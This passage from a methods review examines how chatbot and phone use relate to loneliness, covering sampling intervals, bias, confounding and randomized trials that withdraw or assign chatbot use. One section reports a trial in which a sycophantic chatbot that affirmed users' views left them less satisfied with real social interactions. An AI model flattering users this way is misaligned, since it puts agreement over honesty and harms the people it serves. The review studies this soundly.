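Studies of phones give some reason to think this kind of process is realistic. In *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood*, Minich and Moreno (2024) asked 253 American teenagers at random times about their current mood and their mood before they started using their phones. The teenagers reported better moods during use, but they had to remember the earlier mood and might have felt better soon anyway. *Adolescents' Daily Affect Predicts Their Mobile Phone Use (Not the Other Way Around)*, a preprint, used 3,192 daily observations of 40 adolescents and found that a worse mood than usual in the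 morning predicted more phone use. Despite the title, phone use may still have briefly improved mood, because daily observations could easily miss relief that lasts two hours.

Prompts in real studies are often too far apart to catch such short effects reliably. Wolf, Wörz and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder*, sent four prompts a day at random times, and the median gap between answers on the same day was 176 minutes. The example study's five prompts would be 168 minutes apart on average. Loneliness can last much longer. In the same study, periods of high loneliness lasted an average of 14.6 hours in hospital patients with persistent depression and 7.7 hours in healthy people, among participants who had at least one such period and counting any nights in between. Prompts about three hours apart could therefore track many lonely periods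 but miss a short break within one.

Chat logs let researchers calculate how long before each rating the person's last conversation ended, and use that time as the lag instead of the gap between prompts. They can then estimate separate effects for the first hour after a conversation, the second hour, the next two hours and so on. Because prompts arrive at random times, some ratings will fall in each period. If every participant in the example study had one personal conversation a day, about 3,000 prompts would arrive within an hour of a conversation. Researchers should name one main period in advance and report the results for the others alongside it.

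No choice of lag between prompts would reveal a slow effect like the one in the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues. People in that trial who gave up AI assistants for two weeks were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after they resumed using them.

### Uneven gaps between prompts

The equations above treat the time between prompts as constant. But de Haan-Rietdijk, Voelkle and colleagues (2017) point out in *Discrete- vs. Continuous-Time Modeling of Unequally Spaced Experience Sampling Method Data* that researchers deliberately vary the gaps within a day, and that every night adds a long one. In the example study, two prompts on the same day could be a few minutes or more than five hours apart. A single carry-over coefficient would average over all these gaps.

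A continuous-time model treats loneliness as something that changes all the time, including between prompts. It estimates how quickly a person returns to their usual level, and calculates the carry-over for any gap from that:

carry-over after *h* hours = e^(−*r* × *h*)

Here *r* is the speed of return. If a person's carry-over is 0.3 after three hours, *r* is 0.40 per hour, and their carry-over is 0.67 after one hour, 0.09 after six and 0.02 after ten. *Applying continuous-time models to ecological momentary assessments* (Abplanalp, Reavis and colleagues, 2024) explains that without such a model, two teams studying the same feelings at different intervals can get very different results and have no way to compare them.

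An effect of one variable on another also depends on the interval, but it does not simply shrink. In the simplest case, where use affects well-being but well-being does not affect use,

effect after time *h* = *k* × (e^(−*r* × *h*) − e^(−*s* × *h*)) / (*s* − *r*)

where *k* is the immediate push that use gives to well-being, and *r* and *s* are the speeds at which well-being and use return to normal. The effect starts at zero, builds up while use remains unusually high and then fades.

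Marciano, Driver and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of adolescents’ smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral*, fitted a model of this kind to 45 days of phone logs and daily well-being ratings from 82 adolescents. The same model gives a different answer for each interval:

| | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being predicts later well-being | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
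| Frequency of phone use predicts later well-being | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.000 |

With the estimates *k* = 0.098, *r* = 0.206 and *s* = 1.764 per day, the formula gives a peak at about 1.4 days. The evidence for any effect is weak. The interval around the one-day estimate runs from 0.003 to 0.082, and frequency of use and well-being on the same day were unrelated within a person (correlation −0.003).

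The formula would also give an effect of 0.004 after one hour, but this figure means little because the adolescents rated their well-being only once a day. Abplanalp and colleagues warn that estimates can be biased when measurements are taken much less often than the process changes. They also note that these models assume continuous change and can mislead when a variable consists of separate events. Loneliness may change continuously, but chatbot use happens in separate conversations, and most people's use is zero most of the time.

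It therefore makes more sense to model only loneliness as continuous and to enter each conversation at its logged time, as an event whose effect fades. If a conversation lowers loneliness by 8 points and half of the effect disappears every hour, 4 points remain after one hour, 2 after two and 1 after three. The effects of two conversations close together would add up. Researchers still need to treat nights carefully, because sleep may reset people's feelings in a way that ten waking hours do not. They can leave out the step from the last prompt of one day to the first of the next and see whether the results change. They can also check whether a continuous-time model predicts new ratings better than a simpler one. *A comparison of continuous and discrete time modeling of affective processes* compares the two approaches this way.

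### The bias in short series

Measuring each rating as a distance from the person's own average causes a problem when there are few ratings. If Ana gives an unusually high rating at one prompt, it also raises her average. Her next rating then looks lower by comparison, even if the two are unrelated. This makes the carry-over appear smaller than it is, by roughly

bias = −(1 + *c*) / (*T* − 1)

where *T* is the number of ratings per person. Economists call it Nickell bias, after Stephen Nickell. With a true carry-over of 0.3, the bias is −0.19 for 8 ratings, so the estimate would be about 0.11. For 56 ratings it is −0.02, and for the example study's 140 it is −0.01.

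The bias can also distort the estimated effect of chatbot use. Suppose people who chat for ten minutes more than usual were already 5 points lonelier than usual at the previous prompt. If the model understates the carry-over by 0.19, the estimated effect of those ten minutes will wrongly include about 1 point (0.19 × 5) of loneliness carried over from the previous prompt.

A study with 140 prompts can also have this bias if researchers compare each rating only with others from the same day. Doing so removes the effect of anything that influences the whole day, such as bad news in the morning, but it leaves only five ratings in each series. The bias is then about −0.33, enough to cancel out a carry-over of 0.3. A dynamic structural equation model largely avoids this bias when it estimates each person's usual level as an unknown quantity instead of subtracting the observed average.

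### What a study of communication apps found

The closest precedent for the example study is *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* (2025), which combined phone-use logs with eight prompts a day for a week. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Matthias Haucke and two colleagues recruited 280 people in Germany who had reported at least occasional loneliness and mild distress. Of these, 189 agreed to share their phone data. At each prompt, participants rated how lonely they had felt during the last hour, and the researchers added up the minutes they had spent on messaging apps and social media in that hour.

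People were lonelier when they had used messaging apps more than they usually did, by 0.74 points per standard deviation of use (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.03). For social media, the figure was 0.53 points (0.24 to 0.83). These links don't show whether the use or the loneliness came first, because both measures cover the same hour.

The researchers then fitted a lagged model, in which every variable at one prompt could predict every variable at the next. Loneliness at one prompt predicted loneliness at the next (a coefficient of 0.33). People who felt lonelier went on to use messaging apps slightly more (0.04), which fits the idea that lonely people turn to their phones. Social media use was followed by slightly less loneliness (−0.025), although within the hour it had been associated with more. In the results, social media use was also followed by slightly less social contact (−0.024),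 but one sentence in the paper's discussion says it was followed by more.

We would expect the change of direction for social media if loneliness led people to open the apps and the apps then gave some relief, as in the invented process. The researchers suggest that short-term relief may go with more loneliness in the long term if social media replaces time with other people. A week of data can't test that long-term effect.

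The lagged results are tentative. The coefficients are tiny, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. With seven variables, the model has 42 paths from one variable to another, so about two would look significant by chance. The prompts were 105 minutes apart on average, but the researchers counted app use only in the hour before each one, which leaves out about 45 minutes of an average gap. Even so, the study shows that the design is practical and that a same-hour link can have the opposite sign from a lagged one.

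### Chatbot studies that come close

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have combined timed logs of voluntary chatbot use with several self-report prompts a day. Deng and colleagues came closest. Their 102 participants supplied 17,305 logged exchanges with companion chatbots and all 2,142 mood ratings the study asked for. But participants gave every rating at login or during a chat, and they had been told to use the chatbots every day.

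The researchers tested for trends but did not fit a lagged model. Mood tended to rise within a day, but in one group of 12 people, whose main problem was anxiety, the daily average fell over the first six days. This could be another case where results differ between short and long intervals, but six daily averages from 12 people are weak evidence. The data could still be used to test whether people wrote more after logging in with a lower mood than usual.

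Other studies use parts of this design. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), 60 adults from a university community talked to a chatbot about a recent source of stress every two days for four weeks, and rated their mood before and after. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), participants kept a diary for two weeks. They wrote an entry after conversations with AI about emotional support and could upload the transcript. Neither study measured feelings at times unrelated to a conversation. Sehgal and colleagues had complete records of when people chatted, but only one questionnaire.

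Technology for linking chat logs with momentary self-reports already exists. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser extension that detected chatbot conversations and showed users questions immediately, then again when they later used email for something related. Only eight people tested it, and the study was not about mood.

### When something else came first

Even with perfectly timed logs, chatbot use that comes before loneliness may not have caused it. Suppose Ben rates his loneliness at 16:00, argues with his sister at 17:00, talks to a chatbot about it at 17:30 and feels lonely at 19:00. The argument could explain both the chatbot use and the later loneliness. Adjusting for the 16:00 rating does not account for the argument, which happened afterwards.

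*Identifying daily-living features related to loneliness*, a study of 39 immigrants in Finland, relies heavily on time order. The researchers measured phone use, sleep and activity in the 24 hours before each loneliness rating, to reduce the risk of reverse causation. They concluded that longer outgoing calls "causally increased loneliness". But someone who feels lonely at noon may phone a friend for an hour at one o'clock and still feel lonely at five, so a call can precede a loneliness rating without having caused the loneliness. The researchers also tested more than 100 measures and kept those with significant effects, although about five or six would be expected to appear significant by chance alone. Their results passed three robustness checks, but these can't rule out a cause that nobody recorded. Ausaf and colleagues describe the causal results of their own method more cautiously,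 as estimates that depend on assumptions.

Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have measured, but this becomes difficult when earlier chatbot use affects it. For example, being with other people makes someone less lonely and may also keep them from using the chatbot, but an afternoon with the chatbot may lead them to spend the evening alone. Adjusting for company could then remove part of the chatbot's effect, as with teenagers' closeness to their parents in the social media surveys.

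The epidemiologist James Robins developed two methods for this problem. The first, a marginal structural model, weights the observations instead of adjusting for the confounder in the usual way. Suppose a person records 200 evenings, and chatting in the evening has no effect on their loneliness:

| | Evenings with a chat | Evenings without one | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 40 | 50 |
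| With others | 20 | 80 | 30 |

Average loneliness is 45 on evenings with a chat and 36.7 on the others, a false difference of 8.3 points. To remove it, researchers weight each evening by one divided by the probability that the person would do what they did, chat or not chat, in that situation. An evening alone with a chat counts 1/0.6, or 1.67 times, and an evening in company with a chat counts 1/0.2, or five times. After weighting, the person is alone equally often with and without a chat, and both averages are 40.

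Now suppose the person had also chatted on 100 of the afternoons, chosen at random, and was alone on 60 of the evenings that followed, compared with 40 of the other 100 evenings. The afternoon chats would raise average evening loneliness by 4 points, from 38 to 42, entirely by making company less likely. An ordinary regression that adjusts for company would estimate this effect as zero, while the weighted analysis would still estimate it as 4 points.

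Weights can become extreme when researchers multiply them over many prompts. If each prompt contributed a factor of 1.25, one day's five prompts would give a weight of about 3, but all 140 would give about 37 trillion. The example study should therefore use this method to estimate the effects of chatbot use over a day or so. The method also requires people who sometimes chat and sometimes don't in the same situation, because someone who always opens the chatbot when alone provides no comparison.

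Robins's other method, g-estimation, starts with a guess about the effect. If researchers guess that a conversation lowers the next loneliness rating by 4 points, they add 4 points to every rating that follows a conversation. They then compare occasions with the same earlier loneliness, company and chatbot use, and check whether the corrected ratings are still related to having chatted. If they are, the researchers try other values until the relationship disappears, and the value at which it does is the estimate. The method avoids multiplying weights, but researchers have to specify how the effect works, including how long it lasts.

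Both methods deal only with confounders that the study has measured. Researchers should therefore put the question about upsetting events in the questionnaire, which people answer whether or not they have chatted. Ben's messages at 17:30 would mention the argument, but the chat log contains no arguments from evenings when he didn't use the chatbot. If researchers adjusted for arguments found in the log, they would treat those evenings as free of arguments, which could introduce a new error.

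### Testing for hidden causes

Researchers can look for unmeasured confounders by testing whether later chatbot use predicts earlier loneliness. Tonight's conversation can't affect how lonely someone felt this afternoon, so if the association remains after all the adjustments, something else must connect the two, such as a bad day that affected both.

If loneliness itself leads people to use the chatbot, the test fails even without a confounder. In the invented process, the noon rating averages 60 on days with a 12:30 conversation and 40 on other days. Later use therefore "predicts" a 20-point difference in earlier loneliness, only because loneliness leads people to open the chatbot. Researchers already suspect this kind of reverse causation, so a failed test is hard to interpret here. A passed test is more useful, provided the study is large enough to have detected a link.

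When later chatbot use predicts earlier loneliness, a longer interval between the two can make the result easier to interpret. With a carry-over of 0.3 over three hours, very little of this afternoon's loneliness remains by tomorrow evening. If tomorrow evening's use still predicts this afternoon's loneliness after adjustment for today's use, the likely explanation is something that lasts longer, such as a bad week. Researchers can also run the main analysis on practical messages. If ten minutes of spreadsheet questions were associated with as much loneliness an hour later as ten minutes of personal conversation, time alone at a desk might explain both results.

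A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the result. For a cause that is either present or absent,

false effect = effect of the hidden cause on loneliness × difference in how often it occurs

Suppose the example study finds that people are 2 points lonelier after a conversation, and that arguments raise loneliness by 15 points. If arguments came before 20% of conversations but only 5% of other occasions, they would create a false effect of 2.25 points (15 × 0.15), enough to explain the whole result. If they came before only 8% of conversations, they would explain less than half a point. Researchers can't learn the true rate from this calculation, but it gives them a specific figure to debate.

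Measured influences can help researchers judge how strong a hidden cause might plausibly be. In the German study of communication apps, each extra standard deviation of social contact went with 2.56 fewer points of loneliness in the same hour, a stronger link than the 0.53 points for social media. A hidden cause as strong as social contact could explain the whole social media result if its correlation with social media use were about 0.21, assuming it was unrelated to everything already in the model. For messaging apps, the correlation would need to be about 0.29. Boredom or an empty evening could plausibly be related to app use that strongly.

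## Trials that assign or withhold chatbot use

Statistical adjustment accounts only for the causes that researchers recorded, while random assignment also accounts for those they didn't. If people are randomly assigned to give up chatbots for two weeks, they will on average have had as many arguments, empty evenings and lonely years as the other participants. A later difference in loneliness that is too large to be due to chance must then result from the assignment. It may not result from going without a chatbot, however, because people who agree to give something up may also be paid and expect to feel better.

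### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues' trial, run between May and July 2026, comes closest to combining random assignment, monitoring of chatbot use and repeated self-reports. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific and invited the 1,250 who qualified. Participants had to use ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of the final 625 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. They included the single day to make the control group less likely to drop out or to answer differently because they knew they were the comparison.

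Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. The extension also checked the recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, so the researchers could detect ChatGPT use on phones and other devices. They could not detect use of other companies' phone apps, so they relied on participants to report it, even though doing so could cost them an $80 bonus.

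Participants received a survey at the start, after one week and after two weeks, with two shorter surveys in between. They also received eleven daily questionnaires about their emotional state, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. The effects below are differences between the two groups' changes from the start, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Measured in | Effect of two weeks without AI | *p* |
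|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Surveys | −0.099 | 0.028 |
| Support from others | Surveys | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | Surveys | 0.183 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Surveys | 0.137 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions each day | Daily questionnaires | 0.153 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising | Daily questionnaires | 0.130 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | Daily questionnaires | −0.045 | 0.576 |

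The effect on loneliness would be about 2.5 points on the example study's scale, where people's usual loneliness has a standard deviation of 25 points. The *p* value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 standard deviations, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. Emotional state and general well-being did not clearly change.

The daily questionnaires did not ask about loneliness, so the loneliness result comes only from the surveys. The trial therefore can't show whether people felt lonelier in the first few days before they felt better, or whether they were less lonely on days when they saw more people. The difference between the groups in daily social interactions widened by 0.014 standard deviations a day, and the difference in time spent socialising widened by 0.024, as we would expect if people needed time to find other ways of doing what they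 had used AI for.

Most of these people did not use ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI had been replacing help from other people. When the researchers asked the treatment group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers described turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change.

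The researchers also tested whether social contact halfway through the trial explained loneliness at the end. They found small indirect effects through time spent socialising (−0.025) and satisfaction with social interactions (−0.054). This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign people to socialise more, so a confounder could explain these effects.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had larger reductions in loneliness, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not. If AI replaces human contact, we might expect heavy daily users to gain the most from stopping. The lack of a link with daily minutes counts slightly against that explanation, but participants estimated their own minutes, and errors in those estimates could easily hide a real relationship.

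### Dropout, payment and expectations

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they may not stay comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each group. In this trial, 14% of the treatment group and 26% of the control group did not complete the final survey. Payment may explain much of the difference, since treatment participants could earn $80 for staying off AI, while control participants received $5.71 for their one day.

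Suppose some people's social lives became busier during the two weeks, leaving them less lonely and with less time for surveys. The $80 might have kept them in the treatment group, while similar people dropped out of the control group. The remaining control participants would then be lonelier on average than the treatment group, and giving up AI would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

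By a rough calculation, the 11.7-point gap in dropout would produce the whole effect if, in both groups, leavers' loneliness would have fallen by 0.85 standard deviations more than stayers' (0.117 × 0.85 = 0.099). A difference that large is hard to believe. If only the control group's leavers differed from stayers, 0.39 would be enough, which is still large. But a difference of just 0.09 in both groups would make the confidence interval include zero. Unequal dropout is therefore unlikely to have created the entire result, but it could easily have made a doubtful result look clear. The researchers got a similar estimate when they weighted the analysis by people's chance of staying, although such weights can only account for characteristics they had measured.

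Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, so their expectations may have influenced their answers, as in the Facebook trials. The lack of a clear effect on mood counts against this, because people who expected to benefit would probably have reported better moods too. But participants could infer a good deal about what the trial was studying from its repeated questions about their social lives. Expectations would have less influence on a log of phone calls, if participants agreed to share one, than on either rating.

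The example study could reduce both problems by paying the control group as much as the treatment group for an equally demanding task, such as giving up another kind of website. The two groups would then have similar reasons to stay in the study and similar expectations of benefit.

OpenAI funded the payments to participants through a research grant. According to Zhao and colleagues, the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

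### The effect on people who actually stopped

The figure of −0.099 is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to two weeks without AI with everyone assigned to one day without it, whether or not they kept to their assignment. Of the 263 treatment participants who completed the final survey, 214 (81%) had done so fully.

Removing those who slipped and comparing the other 81% with the control group would reintroduce selection bias. If those who slipped were 0.5 standard deviations lonelier than the others to begin with, removing them would lower the treatment group's average loneliness by 0.19 × 0.5, or 0.095 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the reported effect, and it would appear even if giving up AI did nothing.

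A better method keeps everyone in the comparison. Suppose that the treatment group contains adherers, who stop when assigned to stop, and others, who carry on exactly as before. Assignment can't affect people whose behaviour it doesn't change, so

effect of assignment = share of adherers × effect on adherers + share of others × 0

Dividing by the share of adherers gives

effect on adherers = effect of assignment / share of adherers

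Assuming that nobody in the control group gave up AI for the full two weeks, the effect on adherers is −0.099 / 0.81, or about −0.12. If some did, the divisor would be 0.81 minus the share of the control group who did. The 92% of control participants who kept to their single day without AI do not count towards that share, because the effect being estimated is that of two weeks without AI.

This figure is too large if people who slipped also cut down. Someone who sent ChatGPT two messages in two weeks broke the rule but had almost stopped. If the 19% who slipped got half of the full effect, the true effect on adherers would be −0.099 / (0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5), or about −0.11. The figure could also be too small, because the 81% excludes people who left. If they had all gone back to their usual use, only 214 of the original 306 would have adhered, and the effect would be −0.14. The calculation also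 leaves out people who would never manage to stop, who might respond differently.

With chat logs, this calculation can use minutes of chatbot use instead of sorting people into those who stopped and those who failed. Suppose that assignment cuts average use in the example study by 24 minutes a day and lowers average loneliness by 2.4 points. Dividing 2.4 by 24 gives a drop of 0.1 points for each daily minute cut. Someone who cut down from 30 minutes to 5 then counts five-sixths as much as someone who went from 30 to zero. The calculation assumes that every minute has the same effect and that assignment affects loneliness only through those minutes, so any benefit from the payment or from the satisfaction of keeping a promise would wrongly count as an effect of the chatbot.

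### Lower reported use, unclear logged use

Two weeks after the trial, the treatment group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.164 standard deviations (*p* = 0.016). This estimate is larger than the one during the trial, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, so it is not evidence that the benefit grew. The comparison included only 442 people, 76% of the original treatment group and 66% of the original control group.

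One possible reason for a lasting benefit is that people never fully went back to using AI. In the follow-up survey, the treatment group reported spending 0.434 standard deviations less time with it than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared records of their ChatGPT use, the two groups did not clearly differ in messages, sessions or minutes.

The records don't prove that the self-reports were wrong. The estimate for minutes is −0.114 (*p* = 0.80), which implies an interval from about −1.0 to 0.8, and a reduction as large as the reported one falls well within it. The records also covered only ChatGPT use by people who chose to share them. But the self-reports may still be inaccurate. People who have just been paid to stay off AI may underestimate how quickly they went back, either because they want to be consistent or because two weeks without it have changed how much use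 feels like a lot.

If use returned to normal, something else must have kept loneliness down. People may have kept asking friends for help, or renewed a friendship during the trial that then lasted without their avoiding AI. Their expectations could also have lasted. The example study could narrow down these explanations by exporting everyone's complete log a month after the trial and sending the loneliness prompts again for a few days.

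### The OpenAI and MIT trial

People often cite an earlier, better-known trial for a result that its random assignment did not produce. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for 28 days. The trial was part of a project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab and ran alongside Phang and colleagues' analysis of ChatGPT's own users. The researchers assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations on any subject they liked. These combinations made nine groups, and there was no group without a chatbot.

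The random assignment could therefore show how voice compares with text and how personal conversations compare with others, but not whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of either assignment on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

People who chose to use the chatbot more also had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Although the trial was randomised, it did not assign these differences in use, so this finding has the same weaknesses as a correlation in an ordinary panel survey.

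In the first version of the trial's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, voice chatbots appeared to reduce loneliness compared with text. Those estimates adjusted for how long people had used the chatbot, which was a mistake because being assigned voice or text could itself affect usage. Suppose, in an invented trial, that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness, and that half of each group has a loneliness score of 70 and the other half 30. With text, only the lonely people chat a lot, but with voice everyone does because it is more entertaining. Heavy users then average 70 with text and 50 with voice, so adjusting for usage makes voice appear to reduce loneliness.

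| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 50 people, average loneliness 30 | None |
| Heavy users | 50 people, average loneliness 70 | 100 people, average loneliness 50 |
| Everyone | 100 people, average loneliness 50 | 100 people, average loneliness 50 |

Researchers with a detailed log of what happened after assignment will often want to adjust for it, but in a trial they usually should not. Among people who use the chatbot equally heavily, voice appears to lower loneliness by 20 points, whereas the comparison of everyone correctly shows no difference. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

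Dropout was a larger problem here than in Zhao and colleagues' trial. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. If people dropped out because a version of the chatbot annoyed or upset them, those who remained in that group would have been the ones who reacted better to it.

### What the other group does instead

Trials that assign people to start chatting with AI have reached different conclusions, partly because their control groups did different things. In the largest, researchers asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a 2026 working paper by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, reports that loneliness and depressive feelings rose and life satisfaction fell in the group asked to chat. *Talking to a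 bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that this group also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

This result is in the same direction as the deactivation trial's, and the sample is about twenty times larger. However, people who talk to a chatbot about their lives every day also spend time every day thinking about their lives. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Writing in a diary might do the same, so comparing chatbot users with a control group that carries on as usual can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on one's problems.

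Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another new student or writing one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and by about 2% in each of the other two.

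The chatbot had no more effect on loneliness than a one-sentence journal, though students' moods were less negative after chatting than after writing. It did worse than a fellow student. Both comparisons are valid, but the second matters only for people who would otherwise have texted someone. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) points out that the human pairs also had an advantage because they first met briefly in the laboratory. Most students were not very lonely at the start, which left little room for a chatbot to help.

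Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. The decline alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, since the students in Li's journal group became slightly less lonely by writing a sentence a day. Loneliness scores could also fall because time passes or because people tend to report more bad feelings early in a study.

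A control group can also do something that has little to do with feelings. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 155 people completed the study, so it would probably have missed effects much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations, which is over four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found.

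The Replika trial has two features worth copying. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots from the beginning and end of each session, and the researchers asked for permission to collect the conversations only at the end of the trial, to avoid the observer effect. Participants used Replika for at least ten minutes on an average of 6.6 days a week. The trial also shows why participants' opinions of an effect are a poor substitute for measuring it. People who thought of Replika as more humanlike said that it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on a separate scale of social health were no better.

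### Changing the chatbot instead of removing it

Participants who give up a chatbot know they have done so, and their expectations can affect what they report. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by changing how a chatbot behaves without telling participants which version they have. However, such a trial no longer compares using a chatbot with going without one.

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to befriend the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also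 assigned each participant to discuss either emotional matters or politics.

People's moods improved slightly more after talking to the friendlier versions, by 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but this advantage faded as the sessions went on. After four weeks, emotional health was the same on average whether people had used the friendlier or colder versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness with contact with friends and family, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is much stronger evidence of little or no effect than the Replika trial provides.

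After a month, people who discussed emotional matters with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm or the political ones had done good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The people who discussed politics did better than that group, while those who discussed emotions did about the same. This suggests that the political conversations helped, rather than that the emotional ones did harm. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, so the two samples could have differed from the start.

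Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed whatever the user thought, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. People given the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than those given the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with other people as before, so other people may have seemed less understanding than the chatbot.

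This suggests a different mechanism from the one in the deactivation trial, where people's social contact changed. Both mechanisms could operate at once. But the researchers chose dilemmas in which agreement was most likely to matter, such as whether to end a friendship, so the difference may be smaller in everyday use.

### Dependence in people told to use a chatbot

Trials that assign chatbot use can test whether dependence develops in people who did not seek out the chatbot, which removes one form of selection. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people given friendlier versions were sadder by 6 points out of 100 when conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship. Sadness at parting increased in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, 44% took up an offer to say goodbye to their AI, though many people would do this out of politeness.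 Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as other people were after a single conversation, but this comparison was again not randomized.

The researchers also looked for people who liked their AI less over time but grew sadder to leave it. They estimated that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern. This is at most an early sign of dependence, because being sad when a conversation ends is different from losing control over use, and none of the participants had to go without AI in their ordinary lives.

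Microsoft researchers found a larger change in a smaller study. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use tools such as Copilot or ChatGPT for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the encouraged group. The researchers call the study exploratory, and people encouraged to confide in an AI may feel they ought to report some attachment.

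People's behavior after a study ends may be more informative. Li's students were free to continue, and few of those with the chatbot did, whereas a third of those paired with another person exchanged contact details. Using an assigned chatbot for two weeks does not seem to create much of a habit. Dependence may take longer to develop, or it may develop mainly in people who seek out a chatbot themselves, and trials that assign one are poorly suited to studying them.

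### Why stopping is not starting in reverse

The effect of giving up a chatbot isn't simply the effect of taking one up with the sign changed. A trial of starting compares *Y*(start) with *Y*(continue without), while a trial of stopping compares *Y*(stop) with *Y*(continue with). The two trials also study different people with different histories.

Suppose Ben's loneliness is 40 before he first uses a chatbot. After four weeks of use it is 41, and after a year it is 46, because he has gradually stopped phoning two friends. Without the chatbot it would have stayed at 40. He then gives up the chatbot for two weeks and calls one of those friends.

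| Comparison | Effect on Ben's loneliness |
|---|---|
| Four weeks of starting | +1 |
| One year of use | +6 |
| Two weeks of stopping after that year | −3 |

A four-week trial in which people start using a chatbot would miss most of the harm from lost friendships, because friendships don't lapse in a month. A two-week trial in which users stop would reveal more of that harm, but not all of it, because friendships don't fully recover in two weeks. The results of stopping could also make the chatbot look helpful when it isn't. Someone who relied on it every evening might be lonelier in the first two weeks without it than at any other time that year, even if they would have been no lonelier had they never started.

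The two kinds of trial have also tested different kinds of use. The French trial added personal conversations, while Zhao and colleagues mostly took away help with work and information. Agreement between their results is encouraging, but neither trial replicates the other. Trials that assign chatbot use can also include people who already use chatbots. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, so for them the trial added a new chatbot to an existing habit.

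Each kind of trial leaves out some relevant people. Trials that ask people to start using a chatbot include many who would never otherwise talk to one about their feelings. If chatbots comfort only people who seek comfort from them, these trials will underestimate the benefit to those people. Trials that ask people to stop recruit those who already chose to use AI but, like the Facebook trials, include only those willing to stop for the money offered.

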